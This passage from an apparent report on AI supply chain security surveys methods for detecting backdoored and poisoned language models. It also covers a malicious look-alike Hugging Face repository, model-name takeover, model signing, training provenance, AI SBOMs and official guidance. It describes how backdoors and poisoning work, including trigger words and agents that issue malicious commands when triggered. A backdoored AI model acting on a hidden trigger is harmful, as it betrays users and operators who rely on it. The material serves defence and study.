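A Microsoft team built a scanner that searches for the trigger using only the model's files. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, and the scanner uses this to narrow the search:

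1. It gives the model nothing but the marker that opens a user's turn and lets it continue the text, 510 times with different settings. The output often contains pieces of the poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It collects strings that recur in the output.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and measures how the model reacts. A real trigger usually makes the answers very different and less varied, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

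The scanner does not have to recover the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to part of it.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that always produce the same output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in most but not all of six models trained to write insecure code. These are good results for a method that needs no prior knowledge of the attack. But 13 clean models are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as one in five, which would be far too high for a hub with millions of models. Bullwinkel and colleagues assume that the model learned its backdoor in fine-tuning, so their results may not apply to backdoors planted in pretraining, such as those of Hu and colleagues. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) adds that the scanner cannot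 examine a model available only through an online service.

Other methods try to recover the trigger. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, identified part of the trigger from the weights alone, without running the model, in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. When Khilar trained eight further models to evade the method, the trigger still ranked first in some part of the weights but not overall. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that finds prompts similar to the trigger. For a model with the trigger word "DEPLOYMENT", it ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" first, but none of them set off the backdoor, so they would give an investigator a useful hint but not proof.

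Searching for triggers cannot detect poisoning that works without one. For example, a coding model might have learned to write insecure code in response to ordinary requests. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) points out that there is then no trigger to reconstruct, so a tester has to examine the code the model writes.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, a post on the forum LessWrong, goes further, arguing that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's goal. Models follow countless harmless rules that work like backdoors, such as answering in Spanish when a prompt begins with "Respond Spanish:", so a general search would raise many false alarms. Microsoft's results are evidence against the strongest version of this claim, because the scanner found triggers without information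 about their purpose. The results do not show that the scanner could find a backdoor designed to evade it.

A backdoor may be easier to detect when it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis* describes controlled experiments in which simple classifiers, using a model's internal signals, distinguished almost perfectly between normal operation and a backdoor about to act, even without information about the trigger. For agents, Hu and colleagues recommend checking commands before they run, because a backdoored agent has to issue the malicious command whatever the trigger is.

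### The 2025 guidance on data security

NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), written with CISA, the FBI and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises organisations that use AI on protecting its data. Its advice is most specific on the two attacks that Carlini and colleagues described. It tells dataset publishers to guard against expired domains by providing hashes, and users to discard any file that does not match. It recommends copying content in random order or reviewing it before release to counter timed edits, though the agencies acknowledge that reviewers may still miss subtle ones.

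Text crawled from the open web has no trusted original to hash. The agencies suggest relying on material that appears on many different websites, so that an attacker has to poison many of them. This would do little against planted comments, because that attack already spreads the same claim across thousands of sites. The agencies also advise organisations not to use crawled data they cannot vet. An organisation that follows this advice is still exposed if it uses a model someone else trained on crawled data, as most large language models are.

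Another recommendation is to add enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" the poison. Five months after that recommendation, Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents worked as well among 260 billion tokens as among 12 billion. Extra clean data may still help if the model trains on it after the poison, as in their test of the language-switching backdoor, but a developer who does not know where the poison is cannot arrange that order.

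The agencies want developers who supply models to others to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material. A developer who hasn't found the poison can honestly certify this, and an attacker who uploads a backdoored model can lie. The guidance also recommends signing datasets, but signing doesn't detect or remove poison that is already in the data. The guidance describes no method for finding a backdoor in finished weights, and Microsoft didn't publish its scanner until nine months later.

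## Inventories, signatures and official guidance for models and datasets

Nobody can tell what a model will do by reading its weights, so users depend on knowing who made it and how. On a model hub, they usually rely on the repository's name, but an attacker can imitate a name or take over an old one.

### Look-alike and reused names

In spring 2026, an account called Open-OSS published a Hugging Face repository named privacy-filter, after a genuine OpenAI model. HiddenLayer, the security firm that discovered the fake on 7 May, describes how it worked in *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). The attacker copied OpenAI's description of the model almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole browser passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and other credentials. The function that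 started the download was named as if it checked the files' integrity. The function fetched its commands from a public text-sharing site, so the attacker could change the malware without changing the repository.

The fake reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers both numbers almost certainly inflated. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns and looked automatically generated, which is good evidence that the likes were fake. HiddenLayer gives no similar breakdown of the downloads, so the download count can't be used to estimate the number of victims. Anyone who relied on popularity to tell the genuine repository from a copy would have chosen the fake.

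An attacker can also acquire a name that used to be genuine. Hugging Face identifies a model by its author and title, as in "Author/ModelName", and programs download models by that name. Saraf and Balassiano (2025), in *Model Namespace Reuse*, found that when an author deleted an account, anyone could register the same name and upload a different model under the old title. They describe two situations:

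- **The author deleted the account and its models.** Programs that use the model stop working, which at least alerts their developers. If an attacker then registers the name, the programs start working again with the attacker's model.
- **The author moved the model to another account before deleting the old one.** Hugging Face redirects requests to the new address, so nobody notices a change. If an attacker registers the old name, the redirect stops and the same requests fetch the attacker's model.

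Saraf and Balassiano showed that an attacker could exploit abandoned author names on two cloud services that offered Hugging Face models in their own catalogues, Google's Vertex AI and Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. On each, they found models whose author accounts no longer existed, registered one of the names and uploaded a model that opened a remote connection. Deploying the model gave them access to the environment running it, which on Vertex AI was a container with limited access to the rest of Google's cloud. Google has since begun scanning daily for models whose author accounts no longer exist and blocking their deployment. The researchers also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to names an attacker could claim. They wrote in September 2025 that the risk remained for anyone who downloads models by name alone.

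### Fixing the version

Developers can guard against the takeover of a model's name by requesting an exact version. Hugging Face stores each model in a Git repository, which identifies every saved version, or commit, by a hash of its contents and history. Developers can put this hash in the `revision` setting when they load a model. If an attacker takes over the name, the new repository contains no commit with that hash, so the download fails. The setting also accepts labels such as "main", but these give no protection because they move to the newest version.

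Saraf and Balassiano also recommend that organisations with sensitive systems copy the model to their own storage after checking it. The copy remains available if the author deletes the original. They advise searching code for model names in unexpected places, such as default settings and comments. Few developers seem to take such precautions. Nguyen and colleagues found no hash check among the recurring patterns in code that loads flagged models.

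Fixing the version ensures that a developer gets the same files each time, but it doesn't help if the repository is malicious. Someone who picked the Open-OSS repository and recorded its commit would have received the same malicious script every time, and the script would still have fetched whatever malware the attacker was offering at the time. To avoid picking the wrong repository, users need evidence of who published it.

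### How OpenSSF Model Signing works

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published a standard for signing models in June 2025. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature that covers a model's files together:

1. The signing program computes a hash of every file, including the weights, the configuration and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens.
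2. It lists the files and their hashes in a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest and stores the signature in a separate file, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. After downloading the model, the user runs a program that hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest.
5. The program checks that the signature is valid and that it belongs to the signer the user expected.

The manifest includes more than the weights, so verification would fail if someone altered a configuration file to run malicious code or added an instruction to a chat template.

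Checking the signer's identity protects against look-alikes. The Open-OSS account could have produced a valid signature in its own name, and only a user expecting OpenAI's would have noticed the difference. The user therefore has to learn the right identity from somewhere other than the repository. IBM, which signs its Granite models, tells users to check for the address granite.preview@ibm.com, though IBM's *Signature verification* still calls the feature experimental.

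Publishers can sign models with their own key or through Sigstore, a signing service for open-source software. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends that the training program itself request the signature. Sigstore confirms the identity of the developer or machine and issues a certificate that is valid just long enough to sign one model, so the publisher has no permanent key that an attacker could steal. Sigstore also records each signature in a public log, where a company can notice a model that an insider has signed in its name.

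### Who signs models

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes in its NGC Catalog, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. The catalogue marks them as signed, and users can verify them with NVIDIA's public certificate and a free tool.

Kaggle, Google's data science site, has tried signing models automatically. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) says that Kaggle integrated the standard but also calls the work a prototype and an experiment, so the study is not evidence that Kaggle signs every upload. The prototype signed each model under the uploader's account, with no extra work for the uploader. An attacker with a stolen password would also have received a valid signature.

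Hugging Face has a different, older system, described in its *Signing commits with GPG*. Authors can sign each change with a personal key and receive a "Verified" badge if the matching public key is on their account. The badge links a change to an account but does not show that the account belongs to the company it appears to represent. Signing is optional, and *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a Google white paper by Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), reported that few people used it, probably because managing keys is laborious and signing slows uploads. Sigstore says its software makes it possible to connect OpenSSF Model Signing to Hugging Face. Until Hugging Face checks those signatures itself, users have to check them after downloading a signed model.

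Since 8 June 2026, a build system can upload a model to Hugging Face without a stored password or token, which makes the accounts that publish models easier to protect. Hugging Face announced the change in *Publish models from CI without HF_TOKEN* (2026). The arrangement resembles PyPI's Trusted Publishers.

The time of signing also affects how much a signature proves. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, and the Kaggle prototype signed them during upload, so neither signature would reveal whether someone had replaced a file between training and signing. Google (2025) recommends signing during training and verifying the model every time someone uploads it, deploys it or trains it further. Google notes that even then the signature protects users only if nobody has compromised the training system.

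### Treating training as a build

Build provenance is meant to show how a model was made, which a signature cannot do. Chaudhuri and colleagues apply SLSA's idea of a build to AI by treating training as the build and the finished model as the package. The inputs are the training code, the software framework, any earlier model and the datasets. Fine-tuning and compressing a model are further builds, and each needs its own record.

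*Attesting LLM Pipelines* proposes a detailed version of such a record. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists six kinds of information:

- the datasets, with their versions or hashes and the rules for sampling from them
- the training code and configuration
- the software environment, including the exact versions of important libraries
- settings such as the learning rate, the batch size and the random seeds
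- the type of processor and its drivers
- the start and end times, a hash of the training log and hashes of the output

The developer signs the record and ties it to the hash of the finished weights, so nobody can attach it to a different model.

Chaudhuri and colleagues explain why training is harder to document than compiling a program. Developers keep careful histories of source code, but they may clean, copy or extend a dataset without giving it a new version number. Reviewers can read a code change, but they often can't check millions of documents every time a dataset changes. Training may also be a series of improvised steps on several systems. Because runs are long and expensive, some software lets developers add data or code during a run, which gives attackers another opening and adds an input that developers also have to record.

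Nobody can normally repeat a training run exactly, whereas an independent party can often compile ordinary software again from the same source code and compare hashes. A different hash is a sign of tampering, and SolarWinds now compares three separate builds in a similar way. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) explain in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* why this check fails for training. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order of additions can change the result. In standard double precision, for example, (1 + 10<sup>16</sup>) − 10<sup>16</sup> gives 0, but 1 + (10<sup>16</sup> − 10<sup>16</sup>) gives 1. Graphics processors divide the work among thousands of parallel calculations whose order varies, and the small differences grow over millions of training steps. Two runs with the same data and code therefore produce different weights and hashes even without tampering.

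An attacker who controls the training system can make it train a backdoored model, sign a record stating that it followed the normal procedure, and attach the correct hash. A sceptical customer with the money to repeat the run would get a different hash, but this would not prove tampering, because repeating an honest developer's run would also give a different hash. Cesarano and Monperrus conclude that provenance requires users to trust whoever produces the record rather than the model itself.

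Repeating a training run doesn't produce an identical model, but three methods could make the result easier to verify. The most practical is to separate the steps that do give identical results, such as preparing the data and compressing the weights, and check those by repeating them. Only the training step would then depend on trust. The second is to repeat the training and test whether the two models are statistically similar, though this might miss a backdoor that stays inactive during the test. The third is to use secure hardware to certify the procedure. Neither the second nor the third method is yet available for the largest training runs.

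SLSA 1.2 has no separate track for training. *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (2026), an account of an industry meeting on supply chain security, reports that participants were still discussing how to apply SLSA to AI, for example by issuing a signed record for each training step. Google (2023) had presented the idea almost two years before the meeting, arguing that provenance would let developers find every model that needed retraining after a flaw was found in a framework. Finding those models does not require repeating a training run, but it does require truthful provenance records.

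### The SBOM for AI

A software bill of materials (SBOM) for AI extends the ordinary list of software components to models and datasets. In May 2026, CISA and its partners issued guidance on these SBOMs from the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group, which worked with the European Commission. The guidance sets out 50 elements in seven clusters, to be used in addition to the general minimum elements for SBOMs.

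| Cluster | Elements | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The SBOM's author, signature, version and date, and the tool that generated it |
| System level properties | 9 | The system's components, the flow of data between them, and its use of users' data |
| Models | 13 | Each model's identity, producer, hash, origin, training methods and limitations |
| Dataset properties | 10 | Each dataset's identity, hash, provenance, sensitivity and licence |
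| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Security controls, certifications, policies and links to known vulnerabilities |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Measures of security and of operation, such as robustness and uptime |

The most useful model fields for tracing an attack are the producer, identifier, hash and description. The description should include the model's lineage, such as the model it was fine-tuned from. If researchers find a backdoor in a base model, an organisation can then search for systems that use models derived from it. Searching for the base model's hash alone would miss them, because fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the hash.

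The dataset provenance field covers the sources, the collection method, the creator, the steps for cleaning and labelling, and, for synthetic data, the generation method. Another field records whether one dataset derives largely from another. The dataset hash is less informative for a list of web addresses like LAION-400M, because the hash would not change if an attacker took over an expired domain on the list.

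Some fields allow answers that a computer cannot easily search, such as a link to a document for the training methods. An SBOM author who has no access to the model file should enter the hash as unknown. Companies that use a model through an online service will often have to do this. The working group considered adding a field for a system's autonomy, which would help estimate the damage from a compromise, but left it out because countries may address autonomy in different ways.

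The guidance is voluntary, and the group says that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" to improve supply chain security. It recommends connecting the inventory to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. These can alert an organisation soon after someone reports a flaw in an ordinary package, but a backdoored model can appear in an advisory only after someone has found the backdoor.

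### What NIST and OWASP recommend

*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (SP 800-218A), by Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, adapts general guidance on secure software from the US standards agency NIST to AI. NIST lists it as final since July 2024. It recommends that developers protect weights and training data from unauthorised changes, publish hashes or signatures for their models, and verify any model or dataset they obtain from others. It also recommends analysing data for signs of poisoning before training and recording which data has no known origin. Recording unknown origins is easier than detecting poisoning, since a developer can know that a document's origin is unknown without being able to tell whether the document is poisoned.

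NIST's AI 100-2, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (March 2025 edition), classifies attacks and defences so that developers and researchers can use the same terms. It lists publishing hashes for data collected from the web as a defence, and CISA and NSA recommended the same two months later in their advice on data security.

OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of ten major risks for people who build applications on language models. OWASP (2026) released the current edition on 3 August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* ranks supply chain risks fourth and data and model poisoning fifth. Both were one place higher in the previous edition. According to the security firm Invicti, they moved down after excessive agency, the risk of giving an AI system too much power to act, rose from sixth to third. The lower ranks therefore don't indicate that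 supply chain attacks have become less dangerous.

Invicti reports that the supply chain entry now includes "artifact-trust failure" and that the poisoning entry covers the subversion of fine-tuning. The 2025 edition already advised developers to use models from verifiable sources, check hashes and signatures, maintain an SBOM, and track where data came from and how it changed. This advice largely matches NIST's, but an application developer who uses someone else's model can follow only part of it. They can verify a signature on the model, for example, but usually cannot inspect the data used to train it.

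### What the law requires

None of the guidance from NIST, OWASP or the G7 group is law in itself. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, describes where US and EU rules require something similar:

- **US medical devices.** Since March 2023, manufacturers seeking approval for devices with cybersecurity risks have had to provide an SBOM. Regulators may refuse to consider an application with a deficient one.
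- **US connected vehicles.** Importers and manufacturers covered by a 2025 rule on Chinese and Russian technology must investigate their supply chains and keep evidence. An SBOM is one acceptable form of evidence, but they do not have to file it.
- **US government purchases.** In January 2026, the government withdrew a requirement for software suppliers to attest to their own security practices. Each agency now decides what to ask for according to the risk.
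- **High-risk AI in the EU.** The AI Act requires technical documentation that overlaps with the model and dataset clusters. The law firm noted in June 2026 that these obligations had yet to take effect.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers a much wider range of hardware and software. As adopted in 2024, it requires manufacturers to draw up a machine-readable SBOM that lists at least a product's top-level dependencies. This duty begins on 11 December 2027, though manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. They do not have to publish the SBOM, but market authorities can ask to see it. The Act does not require the G7 group's fields for models and datasets. It also exempts open-source software that nobody supplies commercially, which probably includes many of the models that individuals share on hubs.

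### Four attacks and four safeguards

Suppose a company wants to build its customer-service assistant on a model from a hub. It gets the expected hash and the signer's identity from the developer's own website. It checks the hash, the signature and the build provenance before loading the model, and it keeps an SBOM for AI. The table shows how each safeguard would affect four attacks.

| Attack | Hash | Signature | Build provenance | SBOM for AI |
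|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone swaps the weights file after release | **Prevents:** the hash differs | **Prevents:** the file does not match the signed manifest | **Prevents:** the file does not match the recorded output | **Traces:** shows which systems use the model |
| An attacker compromises the training system, and the developer signs the result | **Traces:** finds exact copies | **Traces:** a public log shows what else the developer signed | **Traces:** shows which models the system trained | **Traces:** shows which systems use those models |
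| An attacker plants 250 poisoned documents in the training data | **Traces:** finds exact copies | **Little help:** the genuine developer signed the model | **Traces:** shows which models used the dataset | **Traces:** shows which systems use those models |
| An attacker publishes a model under a look-alike name | **Prevents:** the genuine model has a different hash | **Prevents:** the signer is not the expected one | **Prevents:** the record does not come from the expected build system | **Traces:** shows where someone installed the fake |

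The safeguards can prevent the file swap and the look-alike because there is a genuine model to compare against. But if the company copied the expected hash and signer from the look-alike's own page, every check would succeed. An SBOM for AI also contains the model's hash, but it would protect against a swapped file only if the company compared that hash with the file's.

When an attacker compromises the training system, the company receives exactly the model the developer released and has no clean version to compare it with. Provenance could still help if the attacker added an unapproved dataset but could not alter the provenance record. The dataset's hash would appear in the record, and a company with a list of approved inputs could reject the model. An attacker who also controls the record can leave the dataset out.

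The poisoned documents are a different problem because every record may be accurate. The developer used the listed dataset, and the dataset has the listed hash. Checking the hash would prevent the attack only if the documents were added after the dataset's publisher computed the hash.

Tracing can begin only after someone discovers the poison. As Chaudhuri and colleagues propose, the developer can then use the dataset's provenance records to identify the models trained on it and decide which to examine or retrain. Customers can search their SBOMs for the same models. Fine-tuned versions are harder to find because each has a new hash and often a new author, and the search misses any version whose author did not record the model it came from.
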